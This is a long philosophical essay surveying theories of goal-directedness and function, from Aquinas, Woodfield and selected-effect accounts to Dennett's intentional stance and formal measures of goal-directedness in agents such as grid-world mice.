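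It is hard to say how close the resemblance to wanting must be. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* accepts that a thermostat illustrates the basic structure. The thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will make it warmer, and closes the switch. The philosopher Ned Block had earlier used the example of a vending machine that sells a Coke for a dime. After receiving one nickel, the machine needs only another to release the Coke, and Block called this state a low-level analogue of wanting a nickel. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* sees no merit in the comparison. One reason to agree is that the vending machine does nothing to get a nickel, whereas the thermostat acts to warm the room.

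Ernest Nagel objected that a tadpole's development has a goal, but nothing in the tadpole is usefully like a desire to become a frog. Okasha agrees that the growth of a body isn't much like the deliberate pursuit of a goal. But the objection assumes that the tadpole's development has a goal. Woodfield's defenders could deny this and say that biologists who describe it that way are treating the tadpole a little like a person. Okasha thinks this more general view of how biologists talk about goals may be defensible.

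Quilici Gonzales and colleagues accept Woodfield's analysis but say it doesn't go far enough, because desires and beliefs may be as hard to understand as goals. If wanting milk is just being disposed to go and get it, the theory is again defining goals by behaviour.

In *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology*, Nissen objected that people don't desire all their goals. For instance, a conscript may dig a trench without desiring one. Woodfield's defenders could answer that he wants the trench as a means of avoiding punishment. The answer works if "want" covers whatever a person does on purpose, but then it is true by definition that people want all their goals.

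Woodfield's core concept fits the representation reading and part of the flexibility reading, since someone must have a belief about what will achieve the goal. It doesn't require consciousness, unless all wants and beliefs are conscious. The broader concept doesn't clearly support any of the three readings until someone specifies how closely the inner state must resemble a want.

### Representations that nobody is conscious of

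Okasha suggests that all goal-directed processes might involve an inner state that represents the endpoint and is essential to explaining how the process works. Conscious thought about a goal would be a special case of this.

This would explain why human action belongs in the same category as keeping a steady body temperature. But people often show little of the persistence that Ernest Nagel looked for. Someone might start learning the piano, give up after two weeks and take up pottery. When one method fails, people may try another, but they may also change their minds about the goal. Okasha thinks we count such actions as goal-directed because they come from a mental representation of a goal, not because they resemble other goal-directed processes.

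The proposal is harder to apply to the tadpole's development, because some state of the tadpole's genome would have to represent the adult frog. Philosophers have defended the idea that genes represent the features they help to produce, but it is more controversial than the idea that brain states represent the world. Okasha doesn't claim to have shown that the proposal covers every case. He says if it picks out the wrong processes, we should conclude that the things people call goal-directed have no deep feature in common.

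Even if the proposal succeeded, it would not support the chain's conclusion. A genome has no beliefs and can't deliberate about means, so if it can represent a frog, representing an outcome isn't enough for intellect. A defender could make the fourth claim true by calling every represented outcome "intended", but then the fifth claim, that whatever intends has intellect, would be false.

### Borrowed goals

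A guided missile looks like a modern version of Aquinas's arrow. Its designers want it to destroy enemy aircraft, but it isn't obvious that the missile also has this goal.

On Kronen and Menssen's reading, Aquinas would say that a missile has no goal of its own, because artefacts have only the ends that people give them. When we say that an oil change is good for a car, we mean that it is good for the people who use the car. Watering a plant, by contrast, is good for the plant itself. Hitting an aircraft is not good for a missile in that sense, because it destroys the missile.

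Rosenblueth and Wiener took the opposite approach to machines. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback, quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road, clearly with the purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or mechanical sensors and controls were guiding it. If both steer equally well, the man is in the same danger either way, but the difference matters a great deal to a court trying to decide who wanted him dead. If there was no driver, the court will ask who built the car and who switched it on.

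A better test is a weapon that pursues victims its designer never meant to harm, because the designer's goal no longer matches what the weapon does. Suppose engineers build a torpedo to sink enemy ships by following the noise of their propellers, and it turns towards a friendly ship. If the torpedo's only goal were the engineers' goal, we would have to say that it was still pursuing enemy ships, but very badly. The friendly crew would have a better chance of escaping if they assumed that it was pursuing their ship.

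If the wind blows an arrow towards a spectator and the spectator steps aside, the arrow flies straight on, whereas the torpedo turns when the ship turns. This is a reason to think the torpedo is directed at the friendly ship in a way that the arrow was never directed at the spectator, even though nobody wanted the ship or the spectator to be hit.

A defender of borrowed goals could reply that the engineers did intend the torpedo to follow propeller noise, as a means to sinking enemy ships, but failed to foresee where this would lead. That is a good reply when somebody chose the rule the machine follows. But a wiring fault could make another torpedo home in on navigation beacons. Nobody would have intended this, even as a means, yet the torpedo would follow beacons as persistently as the first follows propellers. The defender would have to say either that this second torpedo has no goal or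 that some other mind supplied one.

The claim that the faulty torpedo has no goal isn't absurd. A perfect forgery of a banknote has the wrong origin, so it isn't money, and perhaps a goal also needs the right origin. A drawback of this view is that two torpedoes could have the same parts and behave the same way, yet only one would have a goal. An engineer could ignore that difference when predicting where either torpedo would go.

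A machine has a better claim to a goal of its own if it has an inner representation of that goal. A missile that steers by comparing a stored image of its target with what its camera shows may meet the representation reading by itself, whoever stored the image. Aquinas could still ask who put it there, but a goal that came from someone else's mind need not still belong to that person. A father can give his daughter the ambition to become a doctor, for example, and once she has it, the ambition is hers.

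## How organisms can succeed or fail without intending anything

An engineer's purposes can explain what a missile is for, but no engineer made freshwater plankton. If their behaviour can still succeed or fail, there must be a natural standard for it that nobody set. A biological function might be such a standard.

But a function can differ from a goal. In Larry Wright's example, plankton follow the light, but this probably benefits them by helping them escape predators. Behavior like this can meet one standard and fail the other. If fish that hunt by smell moved into a lake, the plankton there could follow the light perfectly and still be eaten.

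Wright believed that a function could be either something that usually accompanies the goal or a later consequence of it. Okasha doubts the second case. Suppose a bird's dance attracts a mate, and mating leads to chicks. If having chicks gave dancing birds an evolutionary advantage, so did attracting mates, because that led to the chicks. Either result could count as the dance's function, and choosing between them is partly a matter of convention. A biologist who wants to know how effective the dance is must still decide whether to count mates or chicks.

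Many things have functions but no goals. The speckles on a ringed plover's eggs help hide them on a shingle beach. The speckles may do this well or badly, but they aren't pursuing anything. If hiding the eggs is a real standard of success for the speckles, and not just an effect that interests ornithologists, then not every standard is a goal, and the chain's third claim is false.

### Evolved programs

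In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" for the goal-directedness of living things. Okasha explains that Pittendrigh wanted a new word to separate this goal-directedness from discredited ideas, such as the belief that evolution itself follows a plan.

In Ernst Mayr's version of teleonomy, an evolved program guides a process to an endpoint, where the process stops. Mayr called a program "closed" if genes fix its instructions and "open" if learning can modify them, and he thought most complex animal behaviour came from open programs. He reserved "purposive" for behaviour that involves a mental representation of the goal. But he also counted a bacterium swimming towards oxygen as goal-directed, so he rejected the chain's fourth claim, that a goal is something intended.

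The first part of the definition doesn't fit all of Mayr's own examples. He counted regulating body temperature as teleonomic, but a healthy body never reaches a point where it stops doing this.

The second part has a bigger problem, which is that what genes do often depends on their surroundings. Okasha therefore calls the program view "at best a metaphor". In many turtles, for example, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes male or female. Mayr wanted the program to start the process, but the warmth of the sand has as much to do with which process starts as the DNA does. A defender could answer that computer programs respond to inputs too, and that the turtle's program contains an instruction for each temperature, but the temperature would still help determine which process starts.

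Even if genomes did contain programs, we would need to know which of their results were goals. A person with haemophilia has a faulty gene for one of the proteins that blood needs to clot. The faulty gene leads to prolonged bleeding as reliably as the normal gene leads to clotting, yet nobody thinks that prolonged bleeding is a goal. The difference is that the normal gene became common because people whose blood clotted were more likely to survive and have children. Mayr did require the program to have evolved. But if the history of selection is what distinguishes goals from other results, the program may be unnecessary.

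### What past selection favoured

Selected-effect theories define a trait's function without appealing to a program, as the effect that led natural selection to favour the trait. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals to survive and reproduce, so only pumping is the heart's function. Pumping is still the function of a heart that has stopped, so a trait can fail to perform its function.

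The philosopher Justin Garson defends an account of functions that doesn't involve values or what ought to happen. He holds that a trait malfunctions when its own make-up prevents it from doing what selection favoured it for, even in its normal environment. In *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function*, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2024) object that this definition is too narrow. A polar bear moved to the Sahara would overheat and soon die. On Garson's definition nothing has malfunctioned, because the bear's fur and fat would still work in the Arctic. Oderberg and colleagues think the bear's body has obviously malfunctioned in an ordinary sense, and they suggest that biologists need both senses.

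Garson could reply that the bear is a healthy animal in the wrong place, just as an unplugged fridge isn't broken. This seems right about malfunction, but the bear's body is still very ineffective at keeping it cool in the desert, whether or not any part of it is faulty.

Selection determines which outcome counts as success, but not exactly how much of it is enough. Speckles spread because they hid eggs better than plainer shells did, not because they met a fixed standard. The theory therefore works better for comparing the effectiveness of two traits than for judging whether one trait is effective.

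Selection can also favour an effect that is bad for the organism. Okasha describes a variant of the X chromosome in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* that prevents males from producing any sperm with a Y chromosome. These males have far fewer viable sperm than normal, but all of those sperm carry the variant. The variant evolved because it benefits the chromosome, not the fly. It is very effective when judged by what selection favoured, but very harmful when judged by how many offspring the fly has.

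If selected-effect theories are correct, either the third or the fourth claim in the chain is false. The function of the speckles is a standard but not a goal, which makes the third claim false. If the word "goal" is widened to cover every selected effect, the fourth claim is false instead, because selection involves no intention. On these theories, hiding the eggs is the function of the speckles because of which eggs survived, and those eggs could have survived without anyone intending it. The function therefore doesn't depend on God's intention, even if, as a believer might say, God intended the eggs to be hard to see and used selection to bring this about.

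### An animal with no ancestors

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and turning a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy's heart would pump blood, but the copy would have no ancestors, so no history of selection would have given its heart a function. If Davidson had a leaky heart valve, the copy would have one too, but only Davidson's would be defective.

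Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the first selected-effect theories, had already accepted this consequence for a similar double. Her theory was about what functions are, not what people mean by the word. On her view, our sense that the copy's heart has a function may be mistaken, just as someone who knows no chemistry may mistake fool's gold for gold.

This is a reasonable defence of a theory of functions, but it helps less with effectiveness. A cardiologist who examined both men would find the same amount of blood leaking back through each valve. Both men would get out of breath on the stairs, and the same operation would help them both. The cardiologist could call either heart ineffective without knowing anything about either man's ancestors.

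A defender of selected effects can point out that the cardiologist is applying a standard of their own, since doctors want hearts to pump well. The case alone therefore doesn't show that the copy's body has its own standard. If it does, that standard must come from something about the copy as it is now.

### Staying alive as a standard

The copy's heart keeps its liver, lungs and brain alive, and they keep its heart alive. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama argue that biological standards come from this mutual dependence. A living thing has to keep taking in energy and rebuilding itself, or it falls apart. The heart's function is to pump blood because the other parts need the pumping to maintain themselves and the whole body. On this account, the copy's heart has a function from its first beat.

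The account also implies that how much is enough depends on what the body needs at the time. The heart has to pump faster on the stairs than in bed. Someone who hasn't breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster, while someone who drank plenty of water on a cool morning can go several hours without drinking more.

A candle flame is a problem for the account because it also keeps itself going. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws up the liquid, and the heat turns the liquid into the vapour that burns. Hot gas rises from the flame and draws in fresh air below. If helping something continue to exist is enough to have a function, then melting wax is a function of the flame's heat, and a flame that goes out in a draught has failed at something.

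Replies usually draw on Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich's 2017 work on biological organisation. *A Matter of Time* cites it to argue that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, but that the standards governing their persistence have different origins. The thermostat's standard comes from its user. A candle flame does not make its own wick or wax, whereas a cell produces and replaces the structures that control its chemistry, such as enzymes and membranes, and these structures enable one another to keep working.

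This difference is real but incomplete, because the flame produces the updraught that feeds it, and the updraught would stop without the flame. Anyone who wants to exclude flames has to explain why making hundreds of its own controls gives a system a standard of success when making only one does not. The alternative is to accept that a flame can succeed or fail to a very slight degree, which is strange but not obviously contradictory.

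Barandiaran and Rama also have to explain why an organism's goal is to stay alive rather than to die, since every organism eventually dies. They answer that most goals are temporary. A goal shapes what an animal does until the animal satisfies it or gives up, and then another replaces it. Each goal also serves a larger one, and the largest is the continued maintenance of the whole organisation.

In Barandiaran and Rama's example, a guest at a party wants a glass of ginger ale, finds none in the fridge, and tries the pantry, then a shop, then a café. How a search continues after a failure is evidence of what the search was for. If the guest just kept opening the same fridge, Barandiaran and Rama would not count the behaviour as goal-directed.

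This account supports the third claim fairly well, at least for living things, because the standard for each part comes from what keeps the whole going, and Barandiaran and Rama are willing to call that a goal. It counts against the fourth claim, since a bacterium can maintain itself without intending to stay alive.

### Behaviour that kills

A female octopus guards her eggs, stops eating, and dies at about the time they hatch. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky reported that brooding females of a Caribbean species abandoned their eggs, started eating again and lived much longer after he removed their optic glands, which lie near the eyes. The females did better after the operation if the standard is staying alive, but worse if it is raising offspring.

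Selected-effect theories easily explain why octopuses brood, since those that guarded their eggs left more descendants. But if the standard is the animal's own survival, nearly every healthy mother makes a fatal error by brooding.

*Mistakes in action* briefly considers self-sacrifice and concludes that not every goal has to prolong the organism's life, since such behaviour may help a colony survive. That could explain why a honeybee stings a bear and dies, but not why an octopus broods her eggs and dies, because octopuses live alone. In 2011 Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Alvaro Moreno proposed treating parents and offspring as parts of one larger organisation that maintains itself across generations. On this view, brooding helps to maintain that organisation even though the mother dies.

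The proposal stretches the original idea. A heart and a liver keep each other alive, but the hatchlings do nothing for their mother. A row of candles, in which each lights the next before burning out, also continues across generations. Defenders can fairly reply that each octopus, unlike a candle, builds and repairs its own body. But that makes the octopus a self-maintaining system while she lives, and doesn't explain why dying for her young counts as success.

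An account must also distinguish the octopus's death from one that benefits another organism. Okasha describes an ant infected by a liver fluke, a parasitic worm. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle, so the climb is effective for the fluke, but it harms the ant's chances of surviving and reproducing. A satisfactory theory should count the octopus's brooding as a success for the octopus and the climb as a failure for the ant, although both behaviours are regular and can be fatal. Selection history can distinguish the two cases, because brooding evolved through its benefits to octopuses, and the fluke's influence evolved through its benefits to flukes.

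### How a blood clot can be a mistake

A group of philosophers and biologists, most of them at the University of Reading, approach the problem through the mistakes that organisms make. In *Mistakes in action*, they judge an action by whether it is reliable, accurate, timely and effective. An effective action is one that succeeds in relation to an opportunity or risk in the environment, such as food or a predator. Nothing in this definition requires intention or consciousness. Their main example is blood clotting, in which nobody would be tempted to look for a plan:

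1. A knife cuts an artery and damages its wall.
2. The damage exposes collagen, a large protein, to the blood.
3. Platelets, which are tiny cell fragments in the blood, have a receptor called GPVI. It responds to repeats of three amino acids on the collagen: glycine, proline and hydroxyproline, or GPO for short.
4. The response activates the platelets, and a clot forms that stems the loss of blood.

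Collagen's GPO triplets activate platelets, which have no receptor for injury itself. *Mistakes in action* calls the triplets a "marker" for injury. A marker is distinct from the thing it indicates, or is only one feature of it, but the two occur together regularly enough for the organism to act on the marker. Injuries vary enormously, and different wounds expose different parts of a collagen molecule, which has several thousand amino acids. The triplets are small and always the same, so platelets can respond to them quickly.

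The gap between the marker and the injury also makes mistakes possible. Clotting can go well or badly in several ways.

| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A clot promptly seals the cut | Effective and timely |
| A clot forms in the right place but is too small to stop the bleeding | Ineffective |
| A clot forms only after the person has lost a dangerous amount of blood | Late |
| Platelets respond to triplets on a fatty deposit in an uninjured artery, and the clot blocks the artery | Mistaken |

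The platelets in the blocked artery may be healthy, since they respond to the triplets just as they would at a cut. Oderberg and colleagues therefore distinguish mistakes from malfunctions, such as haemophilia, which involve damage, disease or breakdown inside the organism. A broody hen that sits on a golf ball is making a mistake, because she is healthy but the ball will never hatch. If an avalanche crushes the hen, that belongs to a third category, "mere failure", because it is something that happens to her and not something she does.

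The chemistry of a marker doesn't determine whether a response to it is correct. *Mistakes in action* points out that a tiny change in the triplets might be fatal, while a much larger one might leave clotting as prompt and reliable as before. The effect of a change also depends on circumstances, since one that made clotting less likely would usually be dangerous but could be an advantage if conditions made clots likely to block arteries.

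Some markers end an action. Nutrients from a meal commonly take several hours to reach the body's tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would overeat badly. Stretching of the stomach helps to end the meal much sooner. Doctors sometimes treat obesity by inflating a balloon in the patient's stomach, which takes up room without providing food. Ending a meal early because of the balloon is a mistake by the standard of feeding the tissues, though the patient may welcome it.

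Mistake theorists have to explain why the platelets' goal is to prevent blood loss and not just to respond to triplets. If the goal were just to respond to triplets, the clot in the uninjured artery would be a complete success. The same problem arises for a thermostat with a candle beside its sensor. In 1984 Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised a version of this problem against Ernest Nagel, using diseases in which the immune system attacks the body's own cells. They argued that Nagel would have to call destroying those cells the immune system's goal. *Mistakes in action* replies that the goal is still to destroy infectious agents, but that the immune system can't distinguish the markers on the body's cells from markers of infection.

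The reply works only if something besides the immune system's own responses makes infection the target. A history of selection could do so, because our ancestors benefited from killing germs but not from killing their own cells. Mistake theorists appeal instead to well-being. They hold that effective action protects or promotes the organism's welfare, so an attack on its healthy tissue is a mistake whatever its ancestors were like.

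On this approach even Davidson's copy could make mistakes. But *Getting it Wrong* (Oderberg, Hill and colleagues, 2025) defines the standard of correctness by the kind of organism, and it isn't obvious which kind the copy belongs to, since it has no parents.

The approach fits the third claim better than the fourth. Oderberg and colleagues hold that goals are essential to functions, so they wouldn't accept the speckles on an egg as an example of a standard without a goal. But they don't think the goal has to be in a mind. *Mistakes in action* distinguishes being goal-directed from "having a goal", because the second phrase suggests a particular explanation of the behaviour. Birds may build nests by following simple rules or by using memory and learning. Researchers should find out which by experiment, and a definition that required one or the other would prejudge the result.

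### Is bleeding to death a failure?

A sceptic can accept the whole explanation of how a cut leads to a clot and still deny that the clot was a success. Blood either stays in the artery or leaks out, and perhaps we call the first outcome a success only because we want people to survive.

Oderberg and colleagues answer that a biological standard doesn't depend on anyone valuing anything. A spider dosed with the sedative chloral hydrate spins a web full of holes. Anyone who knew about the drug would expect a web like that, but the spider has still made a mistake, because the holes make it harder to catch prey. Nobody calls gold dysfunctional because it can't dissolve in water. The spider example is a good reason to distinguish what an organism is supposed to do from what we expect it to do. It is less effective against a sceptic who agrees that we judge spiders and gold differently but asks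 whether we are right to.

A milder sceptic would accept that organisms succeed or fail at surviving, but deny that survival is a correct or proper goal. *Getting it Wrong* concedes that a reduced theory of mistakes could work on this basis, but questions whether it makes sense to call a choice of means successful without a standard for ends. For example, a predator that keeps hunting finds more food but is more likely to be eaten. To judge whether it struck the right balance, we need a way to compare food with safety.

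The example shows that we need a common measure, but not that the measure has to be correct in itself. The expected number of surviving offspring would work, since a biologist could use it to calculate when a fox should stop hunting without believing that the world ought to contain more foxes. The milder sceptic's position is therefore coherent, though it doesn't explain why offspring should be the measure.

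Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, agrees with the sceptic that goals involve value but denies that the value has to be ours. He starts with marbles and pendulums, which are a problem for definitions of goal-directedness based on plasticity and persistence. He imagines hanging a pendulum from a rubber band, attaching it to a balloon and putting a magnet under its steel bob. He then powers the magnet from a distant waterfall and makes the band's length depend on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. The contraption is very complicated but no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. Bedau concludes that a system needs a benefit, not more complexity, to be goal-directed.

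Bedau then imagines an animal that has a marble in a bowl as an organ of balance. The marble moves exactly as it would if the bowl were on a table, but its return to the bottom helps the animal keep its balance, so the organ has a function and belongs to a system with a goal. He denies that the animal's complexity makes the difference, since a solar system could contain something that behaves like the marble and still have no goals. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on complexity alone. However, real animals, unlike solar systems, have a history of selection and maintain themselves, and the example doesn't show that benefit matters apart from those differences.

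Bedau gives three arguments against the view that goals depend on human interest. If they did, nothing would have had a goal before people existed. Undiscovered species would have no goals now. And someone who cared deeply about a marble's return to the bottom of its bowl would give the marble a goal, which seems absurd. These are strong objections to the view that our interest creates goals, but they don't refute the view that clots and plants have no goals and our interest explains only why we talk as if they did.

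The theory also needs a way to tell which things can benefit. Bedau says that water is good for a plant because it promotes the plant's own interests, although the plant wants nothing. A steady flow of water also sustains the whirlpool in a draining bath, but he denies that this is good for the whirlpool. He admits that explaining the difference would require a theory of value. Supporters of self-maintenance can explain it by pointing out that plants produce their own parts and whirlpools don't. But Bedau insists that being good for something is more than helping it to persist, so this difference would at most show which things have interests, not what makes anything good for them.

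Some goals seem to benefit nobody. Woodfield's calf sucks the tip of a cow's tail and gets no milk, and a torpedo with a wiring fault may home in on beacons that no one wants to hit. Bedau could say that sucking normally benefits calves. He couldn't say the same of the torpedo's fault, which has never helped anybody, so he would have to say that the torpedo only behaves as if it had a goal.

Even if Bedau is right, his view gives little support to the chain from effectiveness to goals to intelligence. Shade can be good for a fern even if nothing the fern does is directed towards getting it, so what is good for an organism can be a standard without being a goal. The fern's good also doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, unless value is only something observers project onto nature. Bedau allows that it might be, and accepts that goals might then be projections too.

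## Whether goals belong to the system or to the observer

Selection history, self-maintenance and benefit would each give an organism goals regardless of how anyone describes it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead held that a system has a goal if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour well. This makes goals easy to find but raises the suspicion that they belong to whoever is making the prediction.

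### The intentional stance

Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, a person uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, she assumes it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, she works out what the thing would believe and want in its situation, then expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes Dennett's description of this stance as treating an entity "as if it were a rational agent". A chess player facing a computer can predict that it will take an undefended queen, even if she knows nothing about its program.

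People can take the intentional stance towards anything, but it doesn't always help. Saying that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it travels in a curve. Newton's laws predict the curve, so attributing a want to the stone adds nothing. Dennett thought the thermostat was the simplest artefact that could support the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain that "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it.

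Their clearest case for the intentional stance is a neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it would mostly be a long list of numbers that look arbitrary, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

Dennett's view makes the chain's fourth claim, that a goal is something intended, almost true, because anyone who takes the intentional stance toward a system attributes beliefs and desires to it along with the goal. But the view also makes beliefs and desires so easy to have that it casts doubt on the fifth claim, that whatever intends has intellect. A thermostat might barely qualify as wanting a warm room, but it certainly can't think of a warm room as a goal.

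The obvious objection is that a useful description can be false. Someone who assumed that the spider *Portia* plans its detours would usually predict its route correctly, although the spider only follows a rule about horizontal lines. Dennett could reply that the assumption stops predicting the route once an experimenter rearranges the lines. The objection would be stronger if a system behaved exactly like a planner in every possible experiment and still wasn't one. Okasha points out that no experiment could distinguish such a system from a real planner, so whether they differ is a question for philosophers. He thinks Dennett may well be right that no sharp line separates real beliefs and desires from "as if" ones, though some cases are clearly one or the other.

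### Are goals projected onto nature?

Most people in the mid-twentieth-century debate assumed that goal-directedness was a property for biologists to discover. Okasha gives three reasons to suspect that people project it onto nature instead.

Biologists outside neuroscience and psychology seldom use the term "goal-directed", whereas they use "function" all the time. Okasha recognises that this is weak evidence, because a person can talk about goals without using that term.

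Another reason to think that goals belong to the observer is that the processes philosophers list as goal-directed have little in common. A tadpole becomes a frog, a salamander regrows a limb and a salmon finds its home stream, but understanding how one of these works doesn't help us understand the others. This is a better reason, but it isn't decisive. Bees, eagles and helicopters stay in the air by different means, and flight is still a real property that they share. However, we can define flight without mentioning how things seem to an observer, and nobody has yet produced a generally accepted definition of goal-directedness that does the same.

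The last reason comes from psychology, where many studies suggest that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Perhaps a firefly's mating display and an immune system's production of T cells seem alike only because both remind us of someone pursuing an aim. This bias can't show that there are no goals, just as a tendency to see faces in clouds doesn't show that there are no faces. But it does weaken the evidence for many theories, because philosophers have tested their definitions against the strong impression that a tadpole's development has a goal and a marble's descent doesn't. If a bias produces those impressions, a definition that agrees with them may describe only the bias.

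Someone who accepts that observers project goals onto systems could conclude that goal talk is anthropomorphism and that scientists should stop using it. A milder conclusion is that goal talk isn't literally true but is worth keeping as a heuristic because it helps people find true explanations.

Okasha defends the milder conclusion for evolutionary biologists' common practice of describing animals as wanting things. For example, biologists say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be raised instead. He thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple for it to want this, but that the description is still useful because most of an organism's traits evolved to serve one overall end, reproductive success. Okasha calls this "unity of purpose", and describing what the animal wants captures it by treating its traits as working together.

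The heuristic fails when the unity breaks down. A biologist who treated an ant infected with a liver fluke as a single agent would not understand why it climbs the grass. Whether the heuristic works therefore depends on the ant as well as the biologist. This is a problem for the stricter conclusion, because scientists who stopped talking about goals would need another way to describe the pattern that goal talk identifies.

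Under Dennett's test, a thing has a goal if attributing one to it would predict its behavior, whether or not anyone makes the prediction. Plankton followed light just as predictably before there were people to notice. The argument that effectiveness requires intellect therefore can't rely on the claim that every goal needs an observer's mind to attribute it. Even when there is an observer, it doesn't need much of a mind, since researchers have programmed computers to do the test.

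### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. A program watches something move around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons, and compares two kinds of explanation. A "device" reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last move. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some chance of a mistake at each step. The program starts by treating the two kinds as equally likely, then applies Bayes' rule:

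P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

P(behaviour | agent) is an average over all the agents the program considers, and P(behaviour | device) is an average over all the devices. The table shows how much more probable each path was under the better explanation.

| Path | Better explanation | How many times more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million |
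| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 30 million |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | Nearly 100,000 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The 66-step path shows that something can count as having a goal even if it pursues it inefficiently. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so a system that simply reacted to walls and spaces would be unlikely to get there.

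The results also depend on which explanations the program considers. In another test, the object headed for the magenta balloon, then turned round and went to the green one. "Device" was the better explanation if the program considered only agents that never change their goal, but "agent" was far better if it allowed an occasional change. The path along the walls might also have looked more like an agent's if avoiding walls had been one of the possible goals, but the program considered only the four balloons.

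Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge. The result isn't arbitrary, because two observers who start with the same explanations and give them the same weights must reach the same answer about the same path.

### Better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops a score for how well a particular goal predicts behaviour. The paper represents the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. In its example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

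The calculation has three steps:

1. For every level of success at the goal, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does.
2. Choose the level whose behaviour best predicts what the mouse does.
3. Compare that prediction with a guess that gives every action the same chance.

For a single choice between n actions, the score is:

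score = highest average of log₂ p(action) − log₂(1/n)

Here p(action) is the predicted probability of the action the mouse took. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but base 2 gives an answer in bits.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction gives that action a 90% chance, so its average log probability is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. A guess of 50% for each side averages −1. The score is the difference, about 0.53 bits. A mouse that goes towards the cheese half the time scores 0, because the goal predicts its moves no better than the 50% guess, and a mouse that always goes towards it scores 1.

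A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They mention that anyone who dislikes this could make the score negative for mice that do worse than chance. Without that change, the score doesn't measure effectiveness, since a mouse can get the highest score without ever getting any cheese.

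An easy goal also gets a lower score than a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff. They enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and calculated the best possible behaviour each time. The score fell as the area grew, because more kinds of behaviour would have succeeded.

When the researchers let a program search for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the goal area, so "reach those squares" predicted its path better than "reach the goal area". But the researchers had calculated this behaviour as the best way to reach any part of the area. The goal that best predicts a system's behaviour can therefore differ from the goal that someone optimised it for.

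The comparison with chance also leaves out part of Dennett's idea. Suppose someone models the marble in syrup as choosing at each moment whether to move left or right, with the goal of getting closer to the bottom. The marble always makes the better choice, so it scores a full bit each time. Dennett would say that physics predicts the marble just as well without a goal. Orseau and colleagues' method can account for this because it compares the goal with a mechanical explanation, whereas MacDermott and colleagues compare it only with guessing.

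*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts another definition, from Kenton and colleagues, on which agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if they knew that their decisions affected the world differently. A simple thermostat seems to fail this test, because if an electrician connected its switch to a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that tests of this kind might separate true goals from spurious ones that only fit the behaviour seen so far.

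They also warn that their score depends on which outcomes someone chooses to measure. If a system is directed towards something nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. But anything that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. They therefore describe the score as evidence of goal-directedness, and add that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. This is hard to reconcile with the view that having a goal is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

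### The mouse, the stone and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They start with variations on the mouse:

- **No cheese.** If the grid contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about.
- **The cheese-craving stone.** A stone can't move, so nothing it does could be better or worse than random behaviour at getting cheese.
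- **The black hole.** If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the stone example doesn't refute MacDermott and colleagues, who proved that a system always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect. They think the black hole example is harder to answer, because whether the mouse affects the outcome depends on how someone models the situation. But if every path has the same utility, the score is still 0, which seems right, since the mouse's falling in gives us no evidence of what it wanted.

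The missing cheese is a more serious problem. A mouse that searches every corner of a grid with no cheese scores 0, even though it may have the goal of finding some, just as chemists have looked for elements that don't exist. An experimenter could add cheese and watch what the mouse does, but that measures its behaviour in a different grid.

Rajcic and Søgaard's more general objection is that it is unclear how finely to specify a goal, a problem that also arose with the cat at the mousehole. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. With two mice, if one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculations soon become impractical.

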